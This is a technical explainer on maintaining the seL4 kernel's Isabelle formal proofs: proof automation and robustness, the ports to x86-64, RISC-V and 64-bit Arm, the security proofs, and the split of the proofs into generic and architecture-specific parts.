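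When a developer adds a call inside `suspend` to a function that doesn't write to the idle thread, this command often needs no edit, because `crunch` follows the new call. If the function does write to the idle thread, the command fails and the engineer has to prove a lemma about it by hand. The engineer can then list the lemma in the command, and `crunch` uses it instead of analysing the function's body.

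`crunch` works well when the function and the invariant use different parts of the kernel state. It works less well with threads and page tables, because both are stored in the kernel heap, the model's single map of all kernel objects. A function that changes only threads still appears to change the part of the state that holds page tables. The l4v guide *De-duplicating proofs* recommends proving once that the function leaves every page table unchanged, and deriving all the page-table invariants from that.

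Proofs outside the seL4 project can also be very large. *The Burden of Proof*, by Tan, Donaldson and colleagues, describes a proof about a protocol that keeps processor caches consistent. The proof took dozens of attempts to get right, and the final invariant had nearly 800 parts and led to over 54,000 proof obligations. With that many obligations, nobody can redo them by hand after each change to the invariant.

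### Methods for refinement goals

Refine and CRefine compare two programs, so they need more than `wp`. Refine's basic statement, `corres`, applies the refinement condition to an abstract function and its design counterpart, starting from states that meet certain preconditions. It also requires the results of the two functions to match.

To prove this for a long function, the engineer splits it. Say both functions first choose a thread and then switch to it. There are four things to prove:

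- The two choosing steps correspond, as in the scheduler example earlier.
- The two switching steps correspond, provided that both start with the same thread and that this thread exists.
- After the abstract choice, the preconditions of the abstract switch hold.
- After the design choice, the preconditions of the design switch hold.

The last two are ordinary {P} f {Q} statements, so `wp` can handle them. Methods for `corres` goals automate the splitting and look up lemmas already proved about each pair of smaller functions. If the queue search changes internally, the proof about the choosing step has to change, but the rest of this argument can stay.

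The methods for CRefine's `ccorres` statements follow the C text more closely. `cinit` unfolds both function bodies and lines up their beginnings. `ctac`, the method mentioned in the read-registers example, pairs function calls, and `csymbr` steps over a C assignment that has no counterpart in the design specification. A script therefore partly reflects how the C code is laid out, which is why one extra variable was enough to break it.

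These methods take practice. According to seL4's *Documentation*, the project keeps notes on CRefine and in July 2024 added a guide to debugging the method that generates proof goals from C code.

When engineers notice that they are repeating the same few steps, they can turn the steps into a new method using Eisbach. Before Eisbach, writing a method meant programming in ML, the language in which Isabelle itself is written. With Eisbach, the engineer combines existing methods in the notation of ordinary proof scripts:

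```
method wp_and_simplify = (wp | clarsimp)+
```

The bar means "try the second if the first fails", and the plus sign means "repeat while something works". So this method calculates preconditions, simplifies when that fails, and repeats until neither works. l4v has a similar but more careful method called `wpsimp`. If a later Isabelle version requires a different combination, the engineer edits one definition and doesn't have to change the scripts that use it.

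### Finding, placing and sharing lemmas

By 2012 the seL4 repository had 500 Isabelle source files, called theory files, containing 22,000 lemmas stated by people. Tool-generated lemmas brought the total to 95,000. Bourke and colleagues reported that teaching a new engineer Isabelle was no great problem and teaching them about kernels was harder but manageable, while finding the right lemma among so many was difficult.

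The team therefore wrote `find_theorems`, which is now part of Isabelle. A search such as `find_theorems name: set_thread_state name: idle` lists lemmas with both phrases in their names. An engineer can also search by the shape of a formula, or for rules that fit the current goal. A related function warns people when they state a lemma that already exists, as even experienced team members often did. Isabelle can search only the files it has loaded, so the team added a web page that searched a recent build of the whole project.

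Moving a newly proved general lemma into the file where it belongs can force Isabelle to recheck everything between that file and the engineer's current work, which took from tens of minutes to hours. Engineers avoided the wait by leaving the lemma where they had needed it, under a comment such as "FIXME: move". Colleagues working elsewhere didn't find it and proved it again.

Verisoft had a tool called Gravity that suggested where a lemma could go, based on the lemmas its proof used. The seL4 team built on it to make Levity, which moved the marked lemmas overnight. For each one, Levity worked out the earliest file where the proof could still run, replayed the proof there and kept the move only if the replay succeeded.

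Replaying was necessary because a proof can depend on things that don't appear in its text. Suppose lemma 1 carries the tag `[simp]`, which makes the simplifier use it everywhere, and the proof of lemma 2 relies on this without naming lemma 1. Levity leaves the tag behind when it moves lemma 1, because the tag could break other proofs at the new location. When Levity tries to move lemma 2, the simplifier doesn't use lemma 1 and the proof fails.

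The team ran Levity several times in the last months of the project, with encouraging results, but never made it a permanent part of the nightly build. Some lemmas got stuck in odd places and held up others. Isabelle's internal interfaces then changed so much that keeping Levity working took too much effort, and the team had to start rewriting it.

Duplicates have a direct cost when the kernel or Isabelle changes. If a copied block of proof breaks, the maintainer has to fix every copy, and may not notice that they are copies. *De-duplicating proofs* gives an example with a function `f` and a lemma `f_AB`, which shows that both A and B hold after `f` runs, given P beforehand. Other proofs need A and B separately. An engineer could state two new lemmas, each repeating the precondition P, with a short proof for each. The guide's alternative derives both from the original:

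```
lemmas f_A = f_AB[THEN hoare_conjD1]
lemmas f_B = f_AB[THEN hoare_conjD2]
```

If the kernel changes and `f_AB` needs a stronger precondition, `f_A` and `f_B` inherit it automatically. If they were stated separately, an engineer would have to find and edit both. The guide also recommends writing another lemma once the chain of transformations becomes unreadable.

According to the same guide, proofs accumulate this sort of mess more easily than programs do because Isabelle has already confirmed that they are correct. Once a proof passes, its author has little reason to improve it. The extra work comes at the next change and often falls to someone else. *Proof Engineering* (Klein, Matichuk and colleagues, 2015) puts it as "Verification is fast, maintenance is forever."

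### Which proofs survive a change

Klein and Kolanski give a small example of a brittle step and its replacement. Many kernel proofs depend on the sizes of objects, such as how many bits it takes to index a page table. A script can unfold the definition of one particular size:

```
apply (simp add: PT_16_bit_def)
```

This works until someone renames that constant, or redefines it in terms of another constant that the simplifier has not been told to unfold. Then the step fails, along with every similar step elsewhere. A sturdier version refers to a named collection of all the size definitions, or to a method that does the unfolding:

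```
apply (simp add: bit_sizes)
apply unfold_bit_size
```

Either line can replace the brittle one. When the sizes change, the engineer updates the collection or the method once. The individual scripts can stay as they are, because they specify only that sizes need unfolding.

Other brittle steps depend on incidental details of Isabelle's output. A method that splits a goal into cases may generate variable names, and a later step that uses one of these names fails if the next Isabelle version generates a different one. l4v's rules therefore require authors to name such variables explicitly. They also restrict `auto` to the end of a proof. This method does as much as it can on every goal and leaves whatever remains, so a slight change in what it leaves mid-proof can break all the following steps.

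*A Linter for Isabelle* (Megdiche, Huch and Stevens, 2022) describes a program that looks for patterns like these, mostly taken from a style guide by Klein. The program found 59,573 potential problems in the Archive of Formal Proofs, the public collection of Isabelle proofs, or about one for every 51 lines. The largest group was 23,215 steps that used older methods relying on generated names. The counts don't include l4v, so they show how common these habits are among Isabelle users but don't measure how brittle the seL4 proof is.

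Correcting old proofs was slow. Megdiche and colleagues fixed 168 of the 480 problems they found in Isabelle's main library, and long scripts generally had to be rewritten from scratch. When 22 students used the tool while writing new proofs, more than 60% reported that a typical correction took under a minute. The comparison is rough because the students were writing short proofs for a course, but it suggests that catching problems early saves time. At the time, seL4's automatic style check covered only a small part of the list, mainly leftover search and diagnostic commands.

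Bourke and colleagues found that self-discipline worked passably for a few months, but over longer periods people drifted away from the naming and style conventions unless something enforced them. The drift was worse in proofs than in code, and they suspected this was because proof engineers get used to having the machine flag their errors. Naming was particularly troublesome because thinking of a useful name for a lemma could take longer than proving it.

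#### Scripts or structured proofs?

Isabelle has two styles of proof. A script is a series of `apply` commands that transform the current goal. A structured proof, written in the Isar language, states each intermediate fact explicitly and proves it separately. People often recommend Isar as the more robust style, and *Apply2Isar* (Binder, Lachnitt and Kosaian, 2026) presents a tool that automatically converts scripts to it.

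The choice between Isar and scripts that don't state intermediate facts is less clear for seL4. Bourke and colleagues found that Isar proofs held up better when Isabelle's automation changed, because a proof can resume from each stated fact. But the stated facts mention definitions, so changing a definition meant updating more statements. An Isabelle upgrade is therefore easier with Isar, while a kernel change may be easier with scripts. Isar also led people to leave useful facts inside long proofs, where `find_theorems` could not find them. Both L4.verified and Verisoft used a mixture, and neither project found a clear benefit from either style.

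Mixing proof styles causes trouble when a single proof starts with `apply` steps and then switches to Isar, because the Isar part states the goals that the earlier steps happen to produce. If those steps produce slightly different goals, the statements no longer match.

#### What robustness costs

Bourke and colleagues drew three main lessons. Automation lets people concentrate on the hard parts of a proof, and it shortens scripts, which leaves less to maintain. Search tools become essential once nobody can know the whole proof. Productivity depends on a short wait between making an edit and seeing its effect. To shorten that wait, they would even accept temporary unsoundness, for example by letting Isabelle skip intermediate proofs and check them later. They built a cache that skipped a lemma if nothing it depended on had changed, but scanning the definitions and statements could still take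 tens of minutes.

When a long automatic step fails, the failure gives little information about where the search went wrong. The team found it useful to have versions of its automatic methods that run one step at a time.

Nine years later, Klein and Kolanski discussed more ways to make a proof robust, each with a price:

- Types can rule out bad states before any proof begins. If an address space identifier has a type that holds only seven bits, nobody has to prove that it never exceeds seven bits. But a seven-bit number is awkward to work with in the Haskell program, and introducing a new type is itself a change to the kernel's specifications.
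- Automation is cheaper than manual proof and more likely to survive a change, but building it takes more expertise, and the builder has to guess which changes are coming.
- Abstraction hides details, so changes to those details do no harm. The security proofs, for instance, are about the abstract specification, and many optimisations of the C code never reach them. Finding a good abstraction takes experienced people, who are expensive.
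- Dividing the proof into modules allows people to maintain the parts independently, as with the split between generic and architecture-specific proofs. But the best division for the proof may conflict with the structure or speed of the code.

Abstraction and modules protect the proof only against changes that stay behind the chosen boundary. A change that crosses it can require a great deal of proof work. Klein and Kolanski named the mixed-criticality features and multicore support as cases where abstraction had not been enough.

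Klein and Kolanski's main evidence that the seL4 proof is robust is that it remained in use while growing from one architecture to three. That is good evidence that a skilled team can maintain such a proof, but it doesn't show how much each technique contributed, and they gave no figures for time saved. As co-founders of Proofcraft, they also had a stake in the proof being robust, and they told the audience they were betting the company on it.

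## How was the proof carried from 32-bit Arm to x86-64, RISC-V and 64-bit Arm?

Delivering a message or copying a capability follows the same rules on every processor, so a new port can reuse much of the proof about such operations. In the parts of the kernel that handle the hardware directly, the C code, both specifications and many of the invariants have to change. A port therefore starts from an existing proof, and most of the work is finding and replacing the arguments that relied on the old processor.

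Word size affects almost everything. A pointer takes 4 bytes on a 32-bit processor and 8 on a 64-bit one, so the slot that holds a capability grows from 16 bytes to 32, and other objects change size and alignment too. Word size can also affect Isabelle's automation. l4v's log of edits, *Commit Graph* (2022), by Klein, Kolanski and others, records that Klein removed some simplifier rules about machine words from every architecture because they applied too readily in proofs about 64-bit bitfields.

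Page tables differ in depth and format, as the table below shows. The processors also differ in how they label address spaces. The TLB tags each stored translation with an identifier, so the kernel doesn't have to empty the TLB every time it switches address spaces. On Arm, seL4 can have more address spaces than the hardware has identifiers, so the kernel assigns identifiers temporarily and reclaims them when it runs short. The differences in interrupts are smaller. On Arm, a single range check is enough because the special value for "no interrupt" lies outside the range of valid interrupt numbers, but the RISC-V code needs a second check.

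Hypervisor mode lets seL4 run a whole guest operating system in a virtual machine. It adds an object called a virtual CPU, or VCPU, which holds the guest's copy of processor registers that ordinary programs never access. Floating-point registers are another set, which only some configurations include, according to seL4's *Verified Configurations*.

| | 32-bit Arm, ordinary mode | x86-64 | RISC-V 64-bit | 64-bit Arm, hypervisor mode |
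|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page-table levels | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 or 4, depending on configuration |
| Kernel's own mappings in every program's top-level table | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Virtual CPUs in the verified configuration | No | No | No | Yes |
| Floating point in the verified configuration | Only on the i.MX8MM-EVK | Yes | No | Yes |

### 32-bit Arm

The original proof was for an ARMv6 processor, and for several years all further results were also for 32-bit Arm. In a keynote talk, Heiser (2025) dated the proof of integrity to August 2011 and the proof of confidentiality to May 2013. Integrity means that a program cannot modify data without authorisation. A proof about the compiled binary followed in June 2013.

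Sometime between early 2015 and July 2018, the team moved the proof to ARMv7, the next generation of 32-bit Arm. This was probably the easiest port, because the word size stayed the same and ARMv7 still supports two-level page tables.

In 2011 the team worked out safe upper bounds on how long each kernel operation can take, but this analysis could not be carried over with the rest because execution times depend on the particular processor. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* notes that the bounds apply to machine code on an ARM11 processor, an ARMv6 design. In the *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts*, Heiser lists work at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) to re-establish the analysis for the MCS kernel on 64-bit RISC-V.

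The team had also proved functional correctness for 32-bit Arm in hypervisor mode by July 2018. They again started from the existing Arm proof, but had to add VCPUs, interrupts that the kernel generates for guests, and a page-table format with 64-bit entries. The proof covers the fast path but not floating point. This version had no security theorems according to an older copy of seL4's caveats file, and it still has none. Neither the ARMv7 move nor the hypervisor port seems to have a published effort figure or a named funder.

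### x86-64

Gerwin Klein announced the functional correctness proof for x86-64 on the seL4 announcement list in July 2018, on behalf of the Trustworthy Systems team. The proof did not cover the fast path or two Intel extensions, VT-x (hardware support for virtual machines) and VT-d (which controls the memory that devices can reach). x86-64 had no security proofs and no proof about the binary. The announcement does not state who funded the work or how much effort it took.

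All of those exclusions still apply. None of seL4's verified configurations covers address translation for devices, so the VT-d exclusion is not specific to Intel.

The 32-bit Arm proof appears to have been the starting point. In 2022 Klein removed the function `findVSpaceForASIDAssert` from the x86-64 and RISC-V specifications. It existed to model how Arm looks up hardware identifiers, and neither of the other two kernels used it. The proofs about it were also unused. It was probably copied over with the Arm files and stayed for years because it did no harm.

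x86-64 needed a good deal of new material nonetheless. It has four levels of page tables, and seL4 treats each level as a separate type of object with its own capability. It also has I/O ports, a second set of addresses through which programs reach devices, and the kernel has to control access to those as well.

### RISC-V, and the proof about the binary

Work on RISC-V was already under way when the x86-64 proof was finished. Trustworthy Systems completed the functional correctness proof for RISC-V in June 2020 with money from the security company HENSOLDT Cyber. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, this put RISC-V on the same level as x86-64. The verified configuration has no fast path, no floating point and no hypervisor mode.

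The proof for RISC-V then went further than the one for x86-64. On 5 May 2021, Heiser announced on the seL4 mailing list that Data61 had extended the RISC-V proof to the executable code, again with funding from HENSOLDT Cyber. The result does not depend on trusting GCC, the compiler that produced the code.

The method, called binary verification, uses an automatic tool chain, whereas people wrote most of the other seL4 proofs by hand (Heiser, 2021, *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*). The tools convert both the C code and the binary into a common language that represents a program's control flow. They then pass short sections of the two versions to SMT solvers, which are programs that search for values satisfying a set of logical conditions.

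Suppose the C code computes `x * 2` and the compiler turns this into an instruction that shifts `x` left by one bit. The solver looks for a value of `x` that makes the two results differ. If none exists, the two pieces match, and the tools go on to the next pair. Once every piece matches, the binary behaves as the C code does and therefore, by refinement, as the abstract specification allows.

The tools already worked for 32-bit ARMv7, but moving them to 64 bits was hard because the number of possible states grows exponentially with word size. A 32-bit word has about four billion possible values, and a 64-bit word has four billion times as many. A solver's searches can become too slow to finish, even though it doesn't try the values one by one. Heiser credits a team around Matt Brecknell and Zoltan Kocsis with overcoming this, and RISC-V became the first 64-bit architecture with such a proof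 for seL4.

No other architecture has binary verification yet, so on x86-64 and 64-bit Arm users still have to trust the compiler.

The security proofs for RISC-V followed quickly. Trustworthy Systems (2021) reported the integrity proof on 28 July 2021, 13 months after the functional correctness proof. Its *TS News* (2021) reported the confidentiality proof four months later, on 2 December, naming Ryan Barry as the main author and the Australian Research Council as the funder.

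### 64-bit Arm: a copy of RISC-V

Proofcraft carried out the next port, to AArch64 (the 64-bit mode of Arm processors), with funding from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The work had begun by June 2022, when Trustworthy Systems announced the centre's support. The verified kernel runs only in hypervisor mode.

l4v's history shows in unusual detail how the port began. Rafal Kolanski copied the Haskell program for RISC-V and changed only as many names as it took to make it compile. At the top he put a large "FIXME" as a warning that no human had checked the contents. The design specification started the same way. For the abstract specification, Klein described his first version as "mostly verbatim copy/paste from RISCV64" in *Commit Graph*. These edits carry the date 20 April 2022, but some of the work must be older, because a draft of the invariants for AArch64 dates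 from 11 April.

Copying the specifications was a practical way to start because the copies passed Isabelle's type checks from the first day. The engineers could then replace one piece at a time and see at once whether the rest still fitted. They set up the automatic tests with a long list of exclusions, which they planned to shorten as the verification progressed.

The AArch64 port took its general structure from RISC-V and its Arm-specific parts from 32-bit Arm. RISC-V was a good model because it was a 64-bit architecture with a simple treatment of page tables. It had no hypervisor mode, so Kolanski adapted the code for VCPUs from 32-bit Arm and checked it against the C code. Klein also took the management of hardware identifiers from 32-bit Arm.

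The two engineers then went through the copy, checking each function against the C code and either approving or correcting it. The operation that creates new pools of address-space identifiers needed no change. Others needed new low-level operations, for example to flush cached translations after removing a mapping.

The C code was changing during the port, and the people doing the proof helped to reshape it. Klein wrote a Haskell version of `lookupFrame` before the C version existed, and called it "a bit speculative". In another edit he sketched the interface he expected the kernel to have after the coming C changes.

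A fix from the 32-bit Arm hypervisor proof also saved some work on AArch64. While trying to prove that the VCPU loaded in the processor always belongs to the current thread, the engineers had found a fault in the function that attaches a VCPU to a thread. They fixed it for 32-bit Arm and, according to *Commit Graph* (2023), had carried the fix over to AArch64's abstract specification by February 2023.

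Refine came next. *Commit Graph* shows that in May 2023 Klein copied the basic correspondence theory from RISC-V unchanged. He then added VCPU material from 32-bit Arm to the next file and repaired the lemmas that broke. Over the following days the engineers made what they called a "first pass" through the files on message passing and on deleting objects. They also removed the parts about kernel mappings, which don't exist on AArch64.

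Copying left some unnecessary conditions in the AArch64 proof. One of them, which made sense on RISC-V, required one kernel address to be smaller than another. This was false on boards whose memory starts at physical address zero, because there the two addresses are equal. An unnecessary condition like this can go unnoticed on the first board and then block the proof on the next. Klein eventually deleted it.

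Proofcraft finished the functional correctness proof for 64-bit Arm on 1 April 2024, including the fast path and floating point. The NCSC funded the work, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* (2024). The proof first covered only the TX2 board, and Klein later added two more boards. It excludes the System MMU, Arm's counterpart to VT-d.

The port had taken about two years. The RISC-V port took a similar time or longer, since it was already in progress in July 2018 and was complete in June 2020. These are calendar times, which can't be converted into person-years without knowing the size of the teams.

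Each port also adds to later maintenance work. When Klein moved l4v to a new Isabelle version in early 2022, the log recorded separate repairs to the invariant proofs, Refine and CRefine for several architectures.

### A page table in three layers

Page tables are an example of what the engineers had to change between RISC-V and AArch64. On RISC-V an address has 39 significant bits. The lowest 12 give a position within a 4 KB page, and the remaining 27 form three nine-bit indexes, one for each level of tables. For the address 0x40201000, all three indexes are 1, so the processor follows entry 1 of the top-level table to a second table, entry 1 of the second table to a third, and entry 1 of the third table to the page.

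On AArch64 in hypervisor mode, the top-level table can be larger than the lower-level tables. With 40-bit addresses, for example, the page offset and the two lower levels take up 12 + 9 + 9 = 30 bits. That leaves ten bits for the top level, so the top-level table has 1,024 entries and the others have 512.

#### In the abstract specification

The RISC-V abstract specification represents a page table as a function from an index to an entry. Each entry is invalid, points to a page, or points to another table. One type of table is enough for all three levels. The AArch64 specification has two types, `VSRootPT` for the top level and `NormalPT` for the rest, and each page-table capability has a flag that records which type it refers to. Klein remarked that in the Haskell program the flag "amazingly" affected only the code that creates these capabilities, so he had evidently expected it to cause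 more trouble.

The invariants had to change with the types. Klein and Kolanski (2022), in *aarch64 ainvs*, drafted the new ones by editing the RISC-V file, adding 163 lines and deleting 151. The draft raised the number of significant address bits from 39 to 48. It also extended shorter addresses to a full word by filling the gap with zeros, whereas the RISC-V version repeats the top bit.

Some RISC-V invariants became trivial on AArch64. On RISC-V, the kernel shares an address space with whichever program is running, so every program's top-level table must contain the kernel's entries. The invariant `equal_kernel_mappings` requires those entries to be the same in all tables. If one table lacked them, the kernel would lose access to its own memory as soon as it switched to that program. In AArch64's hypervisor mode, the kernel has a separate set of tables that it never modifies after booting.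 The invariant is therefore defined as "true", and the code that copied kernel entries into each new table was removed.

Other invariants were new. The kernel keeps one table that maps each hardware identifier to an address space, and each address space records its own identifier. The draft requires the table and these records to agree in both directions. For example, if address space 5 has identifier 2, then entry 2 in the table must be 5. Without this rule, two address spaces could have the same identifier, and the processor might apply one program's translations to the other.

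The draft also contains what looks like a slip. One invariant determines what an entry may point to if it points to another table. In outline:

```
valid entry at this level, pointing to a table at base:
    level > 0, and
    the table at base is a top-level table
        exactly when level is the top level
```

The first condition is right, because level 0 is the bottom, where entries can point only to pages. But `level` is the level of the table containing the entry, and the entry points one level further down, so its target should never be a top-level table. As written, the condition on the target table fails whenever the kernel connects an ordinary second-level table to a top-level one, which it has to do for almost every address space. Nobody could therefore prove that mapping a table preserves the invariant. Klein and Kolanski labelled the file a first draft and expected further changes,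 and trying to prove a draft is a reliable way of finding such mistakes.

#### In the design specification

The design specification has to calculate which entry to read. Two Haskell functions do most of this, and in effect they compute:

```
ptBitsLeft level      = 12 + 9 * level
ptIndex level address = the lowest n bits of
                        (address shifted right by ptBitsLeft level)
```

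On RISC-V, n is always 9. On AArch64 it has to be 10 at the top level when the top-level table has 1,024 entries.

Suppose a program uses the address 0x8000201000. The correct indexes are 512, 1 and 1. If the copied code kept only nine bits, 512 would become 0, and the kernel would read the same entries as for 0x201000. When the program asked it to map a page at the first address, the kernel could map the page at the second instead. Klein adjusted the two functions to allow for the larger table and noted that the rest of the lookup code needed no change.

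#### In the C code

In C, an entry is a packed 64-bit word. Every page table starts at a multiple of 4,096, so the last 12 bits of its 48-bit address are always zero, and the C code stores only the other 36.

The Haskell program for AArch64 originally kept a table's whole address, while the C code drops the lowest 12 bits. To relate the two, the proof has to show that dropping these bits and putting them back as zeros loses nothing. A table at 0x80123000 is safe because C stores 0x80123 and gets the original address back by adding three hexadecimal zeros. A table at 0x80123400 would come back as 0x80123000, and the kernel would read the wrong memory. The proof would need to establish at each such step that the address was aligned. In 2023 Klein changed the Haskell program to leave out the 12 bits as well, so a misaligned address can no longer occur there.

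Suppose mapping a page adds an entry at index 5 of a table at 0x80123000. The abstract specification changes only the function's value at 5. An entry takes 8 bytes, so the design specification writes one entry at 0x80123028, and the C code writes a packed word to the same address. Refine has to show that the changes in the abstract and design specifications match, including that no other index is affected. CRefine has to show, bit by bit, that the packed word represents the design specification's entry.

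### Registers that keep their values after a switch

Proving that one program is isolated from another requires the security proofs as well as functional correctness. Refinement extends the results of the security proofs to the C code. Proofcraft (2026) dates AArch64's integrity proof to 29 April 2025 and its confidentiality proof, again supported by the NCSC, to 21 August 2026.

On AArch64, the confidentiality proof came 16 months after the integrity proof, compared with four months on RISC-V. Staffing may explain part of the difference, but AArch64 also had a technical problem that the earlier security proofs had avoided. Its verified kernel includes VCPUs and floating point, while the Sabre Lite and RISC-V configurations that already had security proofs include neither. Barry explains in the summit abstracts that the kernel loads VCPU and floating-point state into physical registers, where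 it may remain when the kernel switches to another thread, and that this required new proof techniques.

An ordinary kernel object stays in memory, so the proof can assign it an owner and then show that nothing else reads or changes it without authorisation. But a VCPU's contents may be in memory, in the processor, or in both with different values.

Suppose a register in guest A's VCPU has the value 3 in memory. The kernel loads the VCPU, and A changes the register to 7. The kernel then switches to program N, which has no VCPU. Since N can't use the register, the kernel can leave the 7 there for now and avoid the work of storing it. When the kernel later switches to guest B, which has its own VCPU, it writes the 7 back to A's object in memory before loading B's value.

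This causes a problem for integrity because A's object changes from 3 to 7 while A isn't running and the kernel is acting for B. The change is harmless, but a simple rule that other programs' activity must not alter A's memory would reject it. One solution is to define the value of A's VCPU as the value in the processor while it is loaded there, and as the copy in memory otherwise. The value is then 7 throughout. But the proof now depends on the kernel's record of whose VCPU is loaded always being correct, and every operation has to preserve that invariant.

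Confidentiality is harder to prove because it involves comparing two runs of the system. If the runs differ only in something that N is not allowed to know, N must not be able to tell them apart. But if A's register holds 7 in one run and 8 in the other, the processor's physical state differs between the runs while N is running. So the proof cannot treat everything in the processor as visible to the running program. It must track whose values the registers hold and show that N can't access them before the kernel replaces them.

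Floating-point registers raise the same issue. A kernel can leave one thread's values in them until another thread needs floating-point arithmetic, which avoids a lot of copying. Kolanski's first AArch64 specification in 2022 avoided this issue by giving each thread 64 floating-point registers in its saved state. It left out when the kernel moves the values, but a security proof has to account for those that remain in the processor.

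On every architecture where it has been proved, the confidentiality theorem applies only between domains, which are groups of threads to which the kernel gives separate periods of processor time. Two threads in the same domain can still learn things from each other through the way they share the processor.

### Proof status in December 2026

seL4's own list of configurations is behind on two points. It still gives AArch64's integrity proof as in progress, and likewise the C proof for MCS on RISC-V. Proofcraft announced the completion of the MCS proof on 29 June 2026, ahead of the 2027 date that Heiser had expected, and is now porting it to AArch64.

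Only the Sabre Lite configuration also has a proof of system initialisation, namely that a start-up program sets up capabilities according to a given description. Proofcraft has started work on this proof for AArch64. Verification of the fast path for RISC-V is in progress.

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Binary | Integrity | Confidentiality | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
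| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite | 2009 on ARMv6, now ARMv7 | 2013 | 2011 | 2013 | Floating point, hypervisor mode |
| 32-bit Arm, i.MX8MM-EVK | Yes | No | No | No | Hypervisor mode |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | By July 2018 | No | No | No | Floating point |
| x86-64 | July 2018 | No | No | No | Fast path, VT-x, VT-d |
| RISC-V 64-bit | June 2020 | May 2021 | July 2021 | December 2021 | Fast path, floating point, hypervisor mode |
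| RISC-V 64-bit with MCS | June 2026 | No | No | No | Floating point, hypervisor mode |
| 64-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | April 2024 | No | April 2025 | August 2026 | System MMU, ordinary mode |

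## How can one proof cover many architectures and boards?

Each port described in the previous section added another copy of the proof files. According to seL4's commit log, the engineers moved Refine into a directory for 32-bit Arm in January 2017 so that other architectures could have their own. By mid-2025 there were five versions of Refine and five of CRefine, including separate ones for 32-bit Arm's ordinary and hypervisor modes. When a developer changes kernel code that all the configurations share, someone has to repair the proof for each. Proofcraft says one challenge of its work is that any kernel optimisation means updating the proofs for every verified configuration.

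Brecknell called the problem of covering many architectures and boards the "matrix problem". The first proof covered one instruction set, one word size, one board and one core. The matrix now includes Arm, x86 and RISC-V, 32-bit and 64-bit words, and virtualisation on or off. Boards and kernel options multiply the combinations further. In *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms*, Klein (2025) put the number of possible kernels at 1,099,511,627,776, or 2⁴⁰, which is the number of ways to set 40 on/off switches.

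Different architectures need different definitions and arguments, so the engineers aim to separate those from everything the architectures have in common. Boards with the same architecture often differ only in a few numbers, and in that case the engineers aim for a single proof that holds for any suitable numbers.

### Separating the architectures

Even when Arm was the only verified architecture, the C code and the specifications separated generic parts, such as threads and message passing, from Arm-specific parts, such as page tables. In the proofs, however, generic and Arm-specific lemmas sat in the same files and relied on each other. The project calls separating them arch-split, and seL4's *Architecture Split* explains how to do it.

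Each generic theory file has a partner for the architecture-specific material. For example, the generic theory about creating kernel objects is `Retype_AI`, and its partner is `ArchRetype_AI`. Each architecture has its own version of the partner in its own directory. Before running the proofs, an engineer sets the variable `L4V_ARCH` to a value such as `ARM` or `X64`, and Isabelle loads the partners from that architecture's directory. Because all versions of a partner have the same name, generic theories can import it without mentioning an architecture.

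Even with separate files, a generic proof might use an Arm fact that happens to be loaded, pass on Arm, and then fail on RISC-V. The engineers guard against this by controlling names. They put all architecture-specific material in an Isabelle locale called `Arch`. A locale is a named container for definitions and lemmas that can also include assumptions, but `Arch` has none and is used only to control names. The command `global_naming ARM` at the top of each Arm section gives everything in it the prefix `ARM` when seen from outside.

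For example, 32-bit Arm has a function `get_pd_of_thread`, which finds a thread's top-level page table. The plain name refers to nothing in a generic theory, so an engineer would have to write `ARM.get_pd_of_thread` to use the function there, and a reviewer can easily spot that prefix.

Generic proofs still have to refer to some things that differ between processors. For example, every architecture defines `empty_context`, a blank set of user registers, but the registers differ. The `requalify_consts` command makes the name `empty_context` available without a prefix, but not its definition. A generic proof can therefore refer to `empty_context` but cannot easily use its definition.

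Each generic theory has a second locale containing the assumptions its proofs may make about functions whose definitions they cannot use. These assumptions are the properties the theory needs from the processor, and every architecture has to prove them.

### One lemma before and after

The function `clearMemoryVM` is a small example. Before the split, the generic theory contained a lemma that it does nothing in the abstract model, and the proof looked up the Arm definition. In outline:

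```
Before
  Retype_AI (generic)
    lemma clearMemoryVM_return: clearMemoryVM a b = return ()
      proof: unfold the definition of clearMemoryVM

After
  Retype_AI (generic)
    assumption clearMemoryVM_return: clearMemoryVM a b = return ()
    lemma swp_clearMemoryVM: follows from the assumption

  ArchRetype_AI (one version per architecture)
    lemma clearMemoryVM_return: clearMemoryVM a b = return ()
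      proof: unfold this architecture's definition
    interpret Retype_AI
```

Here `return ()` is the program that does nothing. The lemma's statement has not changed, but in the generic theory it is now an assumption, and its proof has moved to the Arm side. The lemma `swp_clearMemoryVM` states the same fact with the function's arguments in the other order. Its proof uses only that assumption and nothing specific to Arm, so the lemma stays in the generic theory.

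The last line, `interpret`, joins the two halves. Isabelle checks that every assumption in `Retype_AI` has been proved for the architecture, then makes all the lemmas that depend on those assumptions available without conditions. The engineers wrote this step so that a missing assumption produces a helpful error message.

The interface for a new architecture therefore consists of types and functions with the expected names, plus a proof of each theory's assumptions. Brecknell counted these explicit assumptions as one of the two main gains from the split. The other was a large body of shared invariant proofs, which the team got without looking for neater abstractions.

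An earlier version of the method needed three theories instead of two. Architecture-specific definitions often depended on generic ones, and other generic material depended on the architecture-specific definitions. The engineers therefore put a "Pre" theory before the architecture's theory and the rest of the generic material after it. The current method uses assumptions, so the whole generic theory can come first.

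### How far the split has gone

The abstract specification and its invariants came first. An early step, *arch_split* (Matichuk, 2016), divided the main file of invariant definitions, adding 1,586 lines and deleting 1,270 across 32 files. *seL4 verification* (McInerney, 2024) reported that by the 2024 seL4 summit the abstract invariants were done and work on the refinement proofs had begun.

Kolanski's July 2025 edit, *refine+crefine*, shows what splitting Refine involves. All five versions of Refine had a theory called `Machine_R`, about operations on the hardware. Each contained the same definition of when a property doesn't depend on the part of the model that decides which interrupts arrive, and the same lemma for proving this independence. Kolanski replaced the five copies with one in a new generic `Machine_R`, which is 27 lines long. The rest of each old file became `ArchMachine_R`,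 including a lemma that reading the active interrupt preserves any such property, because the proof of that lemma depends on the architecture. Because of the move, Kolanski also had to repair five copies of a CRefine proof about interrupts, and did so by replacing `wp` with the stronger `wpsimp` in each.

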